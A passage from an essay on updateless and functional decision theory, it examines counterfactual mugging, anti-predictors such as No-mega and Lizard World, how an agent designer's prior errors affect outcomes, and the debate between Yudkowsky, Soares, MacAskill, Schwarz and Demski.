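*The counterfactual anti-mugging* (Caspian 2009), an early comment on Nesov's post about counterfactual mugging, introduced No-mega, a being as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega doesn't ask the agent to make any choice. It describes counterfactual mugging to the agent and predicts whether the agent would have paid if it had never met No-mega and Omega had asked it for $100. No-mega then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have refused and nothing if it would have paid.

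Caspian then imagined a magic box with a probability written on it, which I'll call *n*. When the box opens, No-mega comes out with probability *n*. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses its fair coin and continues as in Nesov's story. The agent may commit itself before opening the box.

A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 when Omega comes out and nothing when No-mega does. A policy of refusing is worth nothing with Omega and $10,000 with No-mega. So the two policies are worth

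paying: (1 − *n*) × $4,950

refusing: *n* × $10,000

and they are equal when *n* = 4,950 ÷ 14,950, or about 33%. Omega has to be slightly more than twice as probable as No-mega for paying to be the better policy. One reader of the comment got 9/29, about 31%, by using payoffs of 10 and −1, which make Omega's request a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth. The size of the request hardly matters, though. If Omega asked for almost nothing, the break-even point would still be only one-third, because No-mega pays every agent that would refuse while Omega pays only on heads.

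Some replies in the discussion were attempts to avoid the choice. One person expected to meet neither being but couldn't rule out "fallible human analogues of either", and so declined to commit either way for now. A person can do that, but an updateless agent always has some policy. If nothing in its code would lead it to hand over the $100, it refuses, and both beings can predict this. Another reply was that one need only commit to paying in the exact situation Nesov described, not to giving $100 to anyone who asks. This narrower commitment doesn't protect against No-mega, which predicts what the agent would do in that exact situation.

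The LessWrong user winwonce, in *All of winwonce's Comments + Replies*, defends an argument from November 2020 that an updateless agent might not pay Omega after all. It starts from equal probabilities for the two beings:

| What happens | Probability | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, coin lands heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, coin lands tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
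| No-mega | 0.50 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

On these figures the agent should refuse. It should still refuse after it has met Omega and ruled out No-mega. By then it has also learned that the coin landed tails. If it may use everything it has learned, paying is worth −$100. If it may use none of it, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000. To get the usual answer, which is to pay, the agent has to reason as if it knew that it was dealing with Omega but not how the coin fell, and in Nesov's story it is never in that position.

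### Can the agent leave No-mega out?

The easiest reply is to appeal to the evidence. One participant in the discussion of *The counterfactual anti-mugging* argued that after Omega appears, the chance that Omega exists is about 1, while the chance that No-mega exists is still almost nothing. An updateful agent can reason this way, but it refuses to pay anyway. An updateless agent can't because, as winwonce says, its decision in Omega's world affects what it gets in No-mega's, even if it is completely certain when the request comes that it is in Omega's.

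A more careful version of this reply holds that the agent is much more likely to see Omega alone than to see Omega with No-mega watching. This difference would matter if No-mega had to be in the same world as Omega, but No-mega only has to predict how the agent would respond to Omega, which it can do in a world where Omega never appears. A participant in the discussion admitted missing this, having assumed that a response to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists.

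The designer can use this kind of evidence better than her agent can. If she learns before deployment that Omega has visited thousands of people and that nobody has ever met No-mega, she can account for this when she sets the agent's prior. She would then know which being her agent is likely to deal with but not how any future coin will land, which is exactly the knowledge the usual answer needs. The same records would not help an agent that read them after its prior was set, at least while it kept ranking policies by that prior.

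Another common complaint is that admitting No-mega proves too much, because one can make any policy win by choosing which extra beings to add. One of Caspian's readers proposed MetaOmega, who gives the agent $10,000 if and only if No-mega would have given it nothing, and another being who kills the family of anyone who isn't an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist". The inverse Newcomb's problem can be countered in the same way. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* suggested a further predictor who fills the opaque box for agents that would *one-box* in the standard problem. A functional agent collects $1,001,000 from this predictor and $1,000,000 from the standard one, while a causal agent gets $1,000 from each.

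That is a good reason to keep No-mega out of someone else's thought experiment. Nesov's readers want to know what an agent should do when Omega is the only being whose payments depend on the agent's policy, and adding another such being changes the question. But this reason doesn't help a designer, who has no guarantee that her agent's world contains only the beings in the puzzle. If the answer changes whenever someone adds a being to the prior, she has to find out which beings belong there.

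According to the cancellation reply, these extra beings matter, but their effects balance. For every being that rewards an agent for refusing Omega, we can describe another that rewards it equally for paying. Participants in the 2009 discussion called No-mega's opposite Metanomega and thought the two about equally likely. If so, their rewards cancel, and the agent can again consider only Omega.

This reply is about the prior, so an updateless agent can use it. But if Omega is improbable, it works only when the two sides balance almost exactly. Suppose Omega has a prior weight of one in a million, so paying is worth about half a cent in expectation. Suppose also that beings that reward refusal and beings that reward payment each have a weight of about 1% and offer $10,000. Refusing is then the better policy if the beings that reward refusal outweigh the others by more than one part in 20,000.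 A designer who has no reason to favor either side has not shown that their weights are that close.

Perfect symmetry would also remove the reason to pay Omega. An impostor could announce Omega's terms word for word, but on heads pay only agents that would refuse. If the agent can't tell the two apart and they are equally probable, the expected gain from Omega on heads cancels the expected loss from the impostor, leaving only the loss of the $100 that the agent hands over on tails. Nesov rules out the impostor by specifying that Omega is known to be honest. A designer who wants her agent to pay needs a reason to think that honest beings are more likely than impostors, and once she has one, she is no longer relying on symmetry.

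The designer may find some evidence about which predictors are more common in what the other parties stand to gain. A lender makes money by lending only to people it predicts will repay, and would soon go out of business if it lent only to people it predicts will default. This is a reason to expect more parties to reward keeping agreements than breaking them. But the seller in the adversarial offer also makes money, by putting money only in boxes she predicts the buyer won't choose, so the designer can't assume that anti-predictors exist only in thought experiments.

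### How much weight should a complicated being get?

The most promising reply is that No-mega is harder to describe than Omega. Ray Solomonoff devised a prior that weights each hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, with every extra bit halving the weight. Another LessWrong user, interstice, used this idea against winwonce. A program for No-mega has to specify both the situation in which Omega asks for $100 and No-mega's reaction to what the agent would do there, so it must be longer than a program for Omega, perhaps by a hundred bits.

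winwonce replied that No-mega doesn't have to simulate the agent's meeting with Omega, since one can predict the output of many programs without running them. This doesn't seem to answer the point. As interstice explained, "simulating" here just means reasoning in some way about what the agent would do in another universe. However No-mega makes its forecast, a full description of No-mega has to say what the forecast is about.

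When the two beings offer the same $10,000, the agent should pay if No-mega's program is at least two bits longer than Omega's. Refusing is the better policy only if No-mega has at least 49.5% of Omega's weight. One extra bit leaves it with 50%, which is just enough, and two extra bits leave it with 25%. At a hundred extra bits, No-mega's weight is less than a million-million-millionth of Omega's and makes no practical difference.

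An updateless agent can accept this argument, because it concerns the weight each being has before the agent observes anything. The argument still has two weaknesses.

No-mega might offer a larger reward than Omega. If its program is ten bits longer than Omega's, a reward of about $5 million makes up for the lower weight. Larger rewards can make up for longer programs, and because a short program can specify an enormous number, the lower weight may never be enough to offset the reward. The designer can prevent this by capping how much any outcome matters to the agent.

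The other weakness is that an anti-predictor can be described without mentioning Omega. A being that rewards agents for refusing every deal of a certain type could have a short description and still make the agent refuse Omega's deal.

### Lizard World

Abram Demski gives an example of such beings in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. An agent starts out with a 50% probability of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behavior for its own sake, and they greatly reward any agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory, apart from its response to this incentive. The agent's policy covers what it would do on Earth, so it would lose the lizards' reward if its policy were to pay a counterfactual mugger there.

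Suppose that the lizards have a prior weight of *L* and offer a reward of *R*, and that an agent on Earth can expect to meet *k* counterfactual muggers. The agent refuses them all if

*L* × *R* > (1 − *L*) × *k* × $4,950.

With one mugger and *L* at 50%, any reward above $4,950 is enough to make the agent refuse. With *L* at one in 1,000, the lizards would have to offer about $4.9 million. If there are no lizards and the agent lives on Earth, it still turns down every mugger, forgoing an average of $4,950 each time for a reward that no one will pay.

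The agent still follows the updateless rule. It behaves like an updateful agent on Earth because doing so benefits it in another branch. Demski notes that the lizards' offer is itself a counterfactual mugging. A designer who looked only at the agent's behavior on Earth might conclude that she had built an updateful agent by mistake.

Unlike a designer who forgets real anti-predictors, this one has included a danger in the prior that doesn't exist. She might do this without thinking about lizards. Demski points out that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, and that a broad prior such as Solomonoff's gives noticeable weight to many strange worlds. Any of these worlds can influence an updateless agent's policy if it offers a large enough reward for some behavior in other worlds.

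The replies to No-mega have less force against the lizards. Cancellation would require an equally weighted world of anti-lizards who give equally large rewards for updateless behavior. That may be roughly right for creatures nobody has reason to believe in, but a good bargain on Earth may depend on a very small difference between two large sums. The complexity reply is weaker because, as Demski observes in the comments, the lizards might reward behavior in many worlds at once, so a description of them doesn't have to single out Earth. He adds that if there is a limit on how much the agent can value any outcome, the lizards have to spread their reward over all those worlds, leaving less for good behavior on Earth. But they could get around this by rewarding only agents that refuse counterfactual muggings everywhere, since an agent that accepted even one on Earth would then lose the whole reward.

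Demski also describes a suggestion from Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor, who think of an updateless agent as striking a bargain between possible worlds. Each hypothesis in the prior influences the policy, with a weight set by the bargaining rather than fixed in advance. Demski asks whether a fair bargain would let the agent mostly ignore Lizard World because its demands are "too greedy". A hypothesis that requires giving up good deals in every other world would then have little influence on the policy. Nobody has worked out the details, and Demski lists the idea as an open problem. It would also have to distinguish the lizards from Omega, who asks for $100 in the tails branch and offers nothing in return in that branch.

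Until there is such a rule, a designer has to decide for herself which strange predictors to keep in the prior. If she removes every predictor that sounds absurd, she may remove an anti-predictor that her agent will really meet. If she keeps too many imaginary ones, her agent will two-box with ordinary predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the two mistakes can cost almost the same amount.

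## Does the loss count against the decision theory or the designer?

The designer from the earlier example is right that one encounter in 100 involves an ordinary predictor, but she has never thought of the anti-predictors in another 2%. Her updateless agent one-boxes and ends up with an average of $10,800 less per encounter than a two-boxer would, or about $108 million less over 10,000 encounters. Whether the theory or the designer failed depends on how one grades the agent.

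### Three grades for one agent

One way to grade the agent is to ask whether its policy has the highest expected payoff under the designer's prior, the probabilities she coded in. This agent passes, since one-boxing is $8,800 ahead under that prior. Abram Demski uses this standard in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he takes "UDT gets the most utility" to mean the highest expected value by the theory's own prior. But an updateless agent that calculates correctly will pass with any prior, even an absurd one. Failing would therefore point to a bug in the code, but passing isn't evidence about predictors.

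Grading by the evidence means asking whether the policy was the best one given the probabilities that the designer's evidence supported. Suppose she had reliable records of 2,000 encounters, with 20 ordinary predictors and 40 anti-predictors, and she dismissed the 40 as clerical errors. Then the agent fails, and the fault is hers. Now suppose the records showed 20 ordinary predictors and no anti-predictors, because the anti-predictors started work only after she deployed the agent. The same agent with the same losses now passes, and it is hard to blame anybody.

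A small sample of encounters can't settle the agent's grade. If anti-predictors account for 2% of encounters, a sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of including none. An assessor who starts by treating every frequency as equally likely would see such a sample and still estimate the share of anti-predictors at 1 in 52. If the share of ordinary predictors is known to be 1%, one-boxing then has an expected payoff about $10,000 lower than two-boxing, so this assessor would fail an agent that one-boxes. An assessor who starts out thinking that anti-predictors are extremely rare would pass the same agent. Grading the agent therefore requires a prior too, though it needn't be the designer's.

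The remaining way to grade the agent is by its results, and on these it fails badly. Its owner will care most about this grade, but results depend partly on luck. Even if the designer had been right about everything, there was a 37% chance that the first 100 encounters would include no predictor. The agent would then have finished $100,000 behind a two-boxer despite having the better policy.

An agent's policy can also affect which situations it faces. In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, refusing to pay costs less on average only because the blackmailer doesn't send letters to most agents who would refuse. A designer who evaluated only the agents that received letters would pick the wrong policy.

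Giving the same mistaken beliefs to agents with other decision theories shows whether the theory contributed to the loss. An evidential agent would also one-box and lose just as much. A causal agent would two-box and escape the loss, even though it shared the mistaken beliefs. In the world the designer expected, however, it would have been $8,800 behind the one-boxer. If she had only those two worlds to consider, the causal agent was the better choice only if the world with anti-predictors had a probability above about 45%. If her evidence supported a probability of 10%, she was right to build the one-boxer, even though it lost.

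### Acts, agents and procedures

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory largely on the grounds that agents who follow it get the most utility. MacAskill objects that this could mean several things. One can evaluate acts, characters, motives, rules or ways of making decisions, and a theory may evaluate one of these by evaluating another. Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for example, judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best rules, so the right act need not be the one with the best consequences.

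MacAskill also separates a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate decides who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. Players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by almost never lying than by calculating the consequences of every remark.

He finds that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between measures of how well an agent does. They refer to its average utility when it faces a dilemma repeatedly, to its utility "in expectation" without saying when the expectation is taken, and to how it would do in other worlds. He thinks they most often mean that an agent running functional decision theory gets the most utility over its lifetime. That is a claim about which procedure is best, whereas causal and evidential decision theory are criteria for judging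 acts. A causal theorist can therefore accept the claim and still hold that two-boxing is the right act.

MacAskill then argues that the best procedure depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares had suggested that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory. MacAskill replies that it depends on her circumstances and on what he knows about them:

- If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows evidential decision theory. If he already knew whether she had the gene, he would prefer causal decision theory.
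- If long-dead predictors had filled opaque boxes for her, he would hope that she follows evidential or functional decision theory. If he knew what was in the boxes and she didn't, he would again prefer causal decision theory.
- If people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, he would hope that she follows anything else.

In the first two cases, the daughter's situation can stay the same while her father's preference changes with what he knows. Similarly, two assessors with different files can grade the same agent differently.

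MacAskill adds that nobody could follow any of these theories all the time, and that he is glad to rely on rough rules himself. He expects the best program for an AI to be much messier than any of the three theories and to depend on the AI's computing resources.

MacAskill proposes applying causal decision theory separately to acts, agents and everything else, which he calls *global* causal decision theory. On this view, a designer who expects ordinary predictors is right to build a one-boxer, because writing that code causes predictors to fill the boxes. The agent still acts wrongly every time it one-boxes. Its acts would have been just as wrong in the world the designer expected, even though one-boxers would have received $8,800 more per encounter there. Discovering anti-predictors therefore changes the verdict on the design but not on the acts, and a causal theorist who accepts MacAskill's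 distinction cannot cite the $108 million as evidence that one-boxing is irrational.

MacAskill also rejects Demski's standard of expected utility by the prior. Suppose someone's prior was that he would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but he tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill thinks Demski's standard would have him choose avocado, which is plainly wrong. Demski replies that the policy with the highest expected value by the prior is to take whichever tastes better. If the prior gives avocado a 60% chance of being the favorite, and only the favorite is worth anything, always taking avocado gets 60% of the available value on average, while Demski's policy gets all of it.

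This answers the sandwich case, but it does not show why anyone should trust the prior. Demski also says that nobody should state a decision problem without a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the *construction*, and that we should judge agents by how well they deal with the construction. In a thought experiment, the construction supplies the probabilities, so the prior is correct by stipulation. But the world supplies the construction for a deployed agent, so Demski's principle seems to favor weighting each kind of predictor by how often the agent really meets it when we grade the agent, whatever the designer believed.

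### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for functional decision theory only in fair problems. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior "in the dilemma at hand". To show why some limit is necessary, they imagine a rule to always choose the act that comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make followers of this rule rich by paying them and punishing everyone else, but that would be no reason to adopt it. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because agents control what they do, even if they don't control which procedure they run.

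This defense excludes an anti-predictor who punishes an agent for its code, but not one who forecasts what the agent will do with the boxes in front of it and pays two-boxers. The second kind is as fair as Newcomb's predictor, since any agent can get the million by predictably taking both boxes.

An anti-predictor who responds to what the agent would do in a different problem is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude her, and one of their examples is a mind reader who pays agents that would two-box in Newcomb's problem. But the exclusion depends on where one dilemma ends and another begins. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* suggests trying to draw the problem as a self-contained tree of choices and outcomes. The inverse Newcomb's problem can't be drawn this way unless the tree also includes the standard problem. The commenter considers that larger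 tree a legitimate problem that functional decision theory solves.

An updateless agent has a single policy for the whole decision tree. From its point of view, the inverse predictor and No-mega respond to that policy and not to its code, so unfairness is not a reason to leave them out of the prior. A definition of fairness strict enough to exclude No-mega might also exclude Omega, who pays on heads based on what the agent would do on tails.

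The requirement of accurate beliefs matters more to the designer. Her one-boxer's beliefs are wrong, so its losses are not a counterexample to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. It would have two-boxed if it had known about the anti-predictors. On Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, the loss therefore counts against the beliefs, and so against whoever supplied them, or against nobody if the designer's evidence was good.

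Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal criterion of fairness. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there is a neutral one. If "depends on" means evidential dependence, he says, evidential agents will often do better than functional ones. Causal theorists will reply that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz sees a reading on which functional agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to functional decision theory.

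Schwarz would rather compare how theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however they arose, while Demski's principle requires us to count how agents come to face a problem. Much of the dispute comes from this difference. Paying is better for an agent that has already received a blackmail letter, but if we start with a population of agents and a blackmailer choosing among them, the agent that refuses may do better. Schwarz grants that functional agents often do better on average across a population of selfish agents, but denies that this is an adequate test of a theory of rational choice. Average performance is close to the right test for a designer deciding what to build, because the designer bears the results of the whole deployment.

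### The exchange of 2026

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the argument in June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He argues that the theory is too incomplete to recommend anything, because nobody can say what else would change if a mathematical function had a different output. He also denies that its followers always get the most utility, since a government might torture them for following it, or they might meet an inverse predictor. In his view, anyone who calls these cases unfair should say the same of Newcomb's problem, which also makes the outcome depend on how an agent decides.

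He adds that evidential agents sometimes end up best off. His example is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people both want to smoke and fall ill, while smoking itself does no harm. Evidential agents avoid smoking because it would be evidence that they have the lesion, and he expects them to be healthier on average. This is little help to a designer, because installing evidential decision theory in a machine would not remove a lesion it already had, and the machine would give up the pleasure of smoking for nothing.

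*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, defends the restriction to fair problems. In a fair problem, predictors may simulate an agent but may not act on which theory it follows, and the agent must know in advance which simulations there might be. A functional agent that knows it will face an inverse predictor two-boxes throughout, so the predictor can make it lose only by simulating an agent that believes it is facing the ordinary problem. But if one predictor can deceive agents this way, another can use the same deception to reward one-boxers. The reply scores five problems as follows.

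| Problem | Functional agent | Causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor deceives the simulated agent and pays if it two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor deceives the simulated agent and pays if it one-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor pays followers of causal decision theory | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor pays followers of functional decision theory | $1,000,000 | $0 |

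If the two deceptive problems have equal weight, and so do the two that reward a theory by name, both agents earn the same total across those four problems. They differ only on Newcomb's problem, where the functional agent earns $999,000 more. But if Newcomb's problem has a weight of 1%, the functional agent falls behind once the deceptive problem that pays two-boxers has a weight one percentage point higher than its opposite. The designer can't assume that these weights balance, just as she couldn't with No-mega and its opposite.

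One commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* accepts that artificial agents may face such predictors, but asks why those agents should assume that their priors over problems are accurate. The commenter sees little point in decision theory if it can't do without that assumption. An example in the same discussion shows why theorists make the assumption anyway. An agent is told that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, but the reverse is true. Agents that follow causal, evidential or functional decision theory all choose A and get nothing. An agent that follows "Bad Decision Theory", which does the opposite of whatever causal decision theory recommends, chooses B and gets $10.

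Nobody would install Bad Decision Theory just because it wins when the agent has been misled. A loss caused by a false belief is therefore not enough to reject a theory. The commenter's worry is still valid for engineers, who can expect some of an agent's beliefs to be false. They need to know which design loses least across the mistakes they are likely to make, and they cannot learn that by comparing only agents with accurate beliefs.

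The two sides disagree less about design than about the word "rational". Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes dispositions that are beneficial to have from dispositions that are rational. He grants that something like functional decision theory might describe the beneficial ones, depending on what the world is like, but he thinks decision theory addresses a different question from how to program an AI. A commenter on the LessWrong reply proposes a similar division, in which causal decision theory is for choosing the best act in a situation and functional decision theory is for choosing the best algorithm across all situations. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) also places the disputed cases outside decision theory, treating them as something like cooperating with one's past self. On any of these views, the designer still has to rely on her beliefs about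 predictors to decide what kind of agent to build.

### Changing what the agent cares about

Schwarz considers an engineer who wants an agent to score as much utility as possible over its lifetime. If somebody in the agent's environment gives functional agents only bad options and causal agents great ones, he says, the engineer should not build a functional agent. Even without such a person, he thinks the engineer could also get agents that cooperate and resist blackmail by keeping causal decision theory and changing what the agent cares about.

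One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma between a woman called Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish causal agent confesses. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she looks at the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Twinky can therefore stay silent without believing that her choice is linked to her clone's. Similarly, a man with enough pride would rather let a blackmailer ruin them both than pay her. If she knows this, she has no reason to threaten him.

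Schwarz says that for a world like ours he would build a causal agent that cares what happens to others. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. He concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with functional decision theory, but denies that this makes the theory's recommendations correct.

The designer of such an agent does not have to code in a probability of meeting predictors, but she does have to judge which values will lead to good outcomes, and she can get that wrong too. Pride protects an agent from blackmailers who want money and can tell that it won't pay. But it would be disastrous against an enemy who wanted the agent ruined and threatened only those he expected to refuse. A designer who had never considered such an anti-predictor would have made the same mistake in choosing her agent's values that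 she could have made in choosing its prior. The mistake might also be harder to notice, because a proud agent that refuses and is ruined has done better by its own values than one that pays. The designer therefore has to measure the loss by what she wanted from the agent.

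## Which errors can the agent's own observations correct?

An updateless agent may learn from experience that its designer was wrong about predictors. It will act on that discovery only if its policy, which it chose using the designer's prior, already provides for that experience. Evidence can still correct many of the designer's errors, but which ones depends on which branches the agent's acts affect.

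### When evidence is enough

Suppose the agent has observed *x* and is comparing acts, with the rest of its policy held fixed. By the prior, doing *a* after *x* is worth

P(x) × V(a, x) + P(not x) × V(a, not x).

Here V(a, x) is the average payoff in the branches where the agent observes *x*, and V(a, not x) is the average in all the others. An updateful agent considers only V(a, x).

Without cross-branch dependence, the second product is the same for every act, so the updateless agent agrees with the updateful one, as in the urn example, and the evidence counts in full. Enough evidence can outweigh a bad prior, provided that the prior gave the truth some weight. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior weight by how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence, so a hypothesis with zero prior weight stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

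When the act does affect payoffs in other branches, the second product matters. The agent may be certain that those branches didn't happen, but they keep the weight the designer gave them. If she put too much weight on a predictor there, no observation will reduce that weight. Long experience can make the error more harmful, because the more the agent has seen, the less probable its exact history was beforehand. P(x) therefore shrinks, and the agent's actual branch counts for less against the others.

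(If the act also affects whether the agent observes *x* at all, as refusing to pay affects whether a blackmailer sends his letter, P(x) varies with the act too. The sum then has to be worked out branch by branch.)

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a technical post on a variant of updateless decision theory, divides the value of an act into its effects on the future, on the past and on other branches. It adds a correction for cases where the agent's earlier self expected its later self to choose badly. Ordinary learning deals with effects on the future. The errors that evidence can't correct are in the terms for the past and other branches.

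### Five empty boxes

A repeated version of Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on what the prior includes. The case is invented, and its figures come from simple arithmetic, not from the literature. An agent meets the same predictor repeatedly. Unknown to the designer, the predictor is an anti-predictor who is right 99% of the time. Each forecast concerns only the agent's next choice, given its record so far. The designer makes the agent one-box in the first five encounters and then lets it follow its policy. All five opaque boxes are empty.

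Suppose first that the prior allows only ordinary predictors who are right 99% of the time and err independently. This prior gives five empty boxes in a row a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. But the agent has no other explanation, so it still believes that an ordinary predictor has made five mistakes. It expects $990,000 from one-boxing next time and $11,000 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes forever. This costs it an average of $981,000 per encounter with the real anti-predictor.

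This happens because the prior left out the true hypothesis, not because the agent is updateless. The agent's choice after five empty boxes affects only branches where it has found five empty boxes, so an evidential agent that updated on every box would make the same choice.

Now suppose the designer put 90% on the ordinary predictor and 10% on someone filling each box at random with a probability of 50%. An empty box has a probability of 1% under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second, so each empty box divides the odds of a predictor by 50.

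| Empty boxes so far | Probability of an ordinary predictor | One-boxing minus two-boxing, next encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | +$881,000 |
| 1 | 15% | +$148,000 |
| 2 | 0.36% | +$2,500 |
| 3 | 0.007% | −$929 |
| 5 | 0.000003% | −$1,000 |

An agent with this prior two-boxes as soon as the designer lets it choose, and it would have switched after the third box if it had been free to. Two-boxing is the right act against an anti-predictor, but the agent does it for the wrong reason, because it thinks that the contents don't depend on its choice and that it may as well collect the $1,000.

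The agent's later experience strengthens its mistake. The anti-predictor now expects two-boxing, so she fills nearly every box. An ordinary predictor would have left nearly every box empty, so each full box makes the agent more confident that the boxes are filled at random.

The false belief loses the agent no money until the payoffs change. Suppose the transparent box is now empty and taking it costs $1. An agent that believes the boxes are random sees no reason to pay, so it goes back to one-boxing. The anti-predictor predicts this and stops filling the opaque box. The agent saves $1 per round but gives up $980,000 on average, and it attributes every empty box to bad luck.

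The designer could have prevented this by giving the truth a small prior probability. If the designer had given a one in a thousand chance to an anti-predictor who is right 99% of the time, each box would have almost doubled the odds of an anti-predictor against random filling. After the seventh box, the anti-predictor would have been the more likely explanation.

### When the act affects other branches

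One change to the example stops the agent from acting on the same evidence. Suppose the designer believes that an ordinary predictor fills the *first* box only if she expects the agent to always one-box, even after five empty boxes. The prior still assigns 90% to this predictor and 10% to random filling.

Under that prior, a policy of switching after five empty boxes loses 0.9 × 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $882,000 on the first box. Switching gains an extra $1,000 per encounter if the boxes are random and the first five are empty. The prior probability of that is 0.1 × 1/32, so the expected gain is about $3.13 per encounter. Switching is the better policy only if the agent expects more than 282,000 further encounters.

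If it expects fewer, it keeps one-boxing, even though it is as sure as before that it is not dealing with an ordinary predictor. Its calculation still counts $882,000 for the first box in a branch that didn't happen, so it loses $981,000 per encounter with the real anti-predictor.

A reader of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), which describes Lizard World, pointed out that updateful agents can have incurable priors too. An agent might start out confident that a god who never intervenes in this life rewards people after death for not eating apples, and therefore never eat one. Demski agrees, but he thinks updateless agents have the worse problem. The designer of an updateful agent can rely on evidence to lower the weight of hypotheses that predict badly. She can also favor simple hypotheses or directly correct the agent's estimates of how good an outcome would be. Evidence and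 correction don't change the prior weight of Lizard World and other branches that reward behavior elsewhere, and Demski doubts that favoring simplicity would exclude them.

In the same discussion, Demski gives an example in which the dependence comes from what the agent values. A machine doesn't know whether it should value puppies or rainbows, and its prior gives each an even chance. It will observe which is right before it acts. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are right, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies are right, because puppies are harder to make. In the last column, what the machine would make in the universe where the other hypothesis is true also counts at full value under each hypothesis.

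| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own universe | Each hypothesis values both universes |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever the evidence favors | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever the evidence opposes | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the best policy is to follow the evidence. In the last column, the best policy is to make rainbows even after learning that puppies were the right thing to value. Demski calls this second kind of hypothesis a "nosy neighbor".

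Even with cross-branch dependence, the agent can learn from any earlier observation shared by all the branches its act affects. Updating on that observation multiplies the weights of those branches by the same number, which leaves the ranking of acts unchanged.

For example, suppose that Omega offers the agent counterfactual mugging every week, with a new toss of the same coin each time. Omega forecasts what the agent would do that week, given the tosses so far. The coin actually lands heads once in 200 tosses, but the designer is 99% sure that it is fair and gives the true bias a probability of 1%. The agent pays at first. If every toss lands tails, it stops paying after the fourteenth, because the coin now looks so biased that paying has a negative expected value. The agent can use the earlier tosses because they are part of its history whether the next one lands heads or tails, but it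 can't use the latest toss, because Omega's reward is in the branch where that toss went the other way.

### One coin, every week

In Demski's own example, from his 2024 essay, Omega tosses a fair coin only once. It lands tails, and the agent pays $100. Omega returns the next week with the same request, explains that it is still using the first toss, and will keep returning every week forever. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week in which a simulated agent in the tails case paid.

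Under the prior, each week's payment is worth the same $4,950 as the first, so the updateless agent pays every week forever. (Demski assumes that the agent can afford it, that every dollar matters equally, and that later money counts for somewhat less, which keeps the totals finite.) Paying in some weeks and refusing in others would be worth less than always paying and more than always refusing. After 100 weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 to benefit a branch that it has known since the first week didn't happen.

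If the coin is fair, agents with this policy still do better on average, because half of them collect $10,000 a week. If the designer was wrong and heads had only a 1 in 200 chance, the policy loses an expected $49.50 a week. Further visits can't reveal the mistake because the coin isn't tossed again. The first toss was some evidence of bias, but the agent can't use it, for the reason given above.

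It is unclear how much the example proves. Some of Demski's readers would happily pay forever. One said it is equivalent to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another asked why repetition should matter any more than higher stakes. Demski conceded that the story persuades only people who already share his intuition. He also offered a version in which Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. One reader would pay in the coin version but not in this one, because a world where π had a different digit might conflict with other things we know.

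Demski suggests that the agent might agree to pay only some of the time. Suppose it has $500 and Omega will come five times. The agent picks the number of payments that maximizes the *product* of its final wealth in the heads and tails branches, rather than the average. This is the rule for a Nash bargain, a standard model of a fair agreement between two parties, if each gets nothing when they fail to agree.

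| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. This limits its loss but doesn't correct its beliefs, since it would stop after two payments even if the coin were fair. Demski admits that this is a toy analysis, and it doesn't explain why the agent in the tails branch would agree to a bargain that offers it nothing.

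### Two conditions for learning

Demski also tries to define what it would mean for an updateless agent to learn. The agent starts with a prior, P₀. Updating P₀ on the information the agent actually receives would produce P₁, then P₂, and so on.

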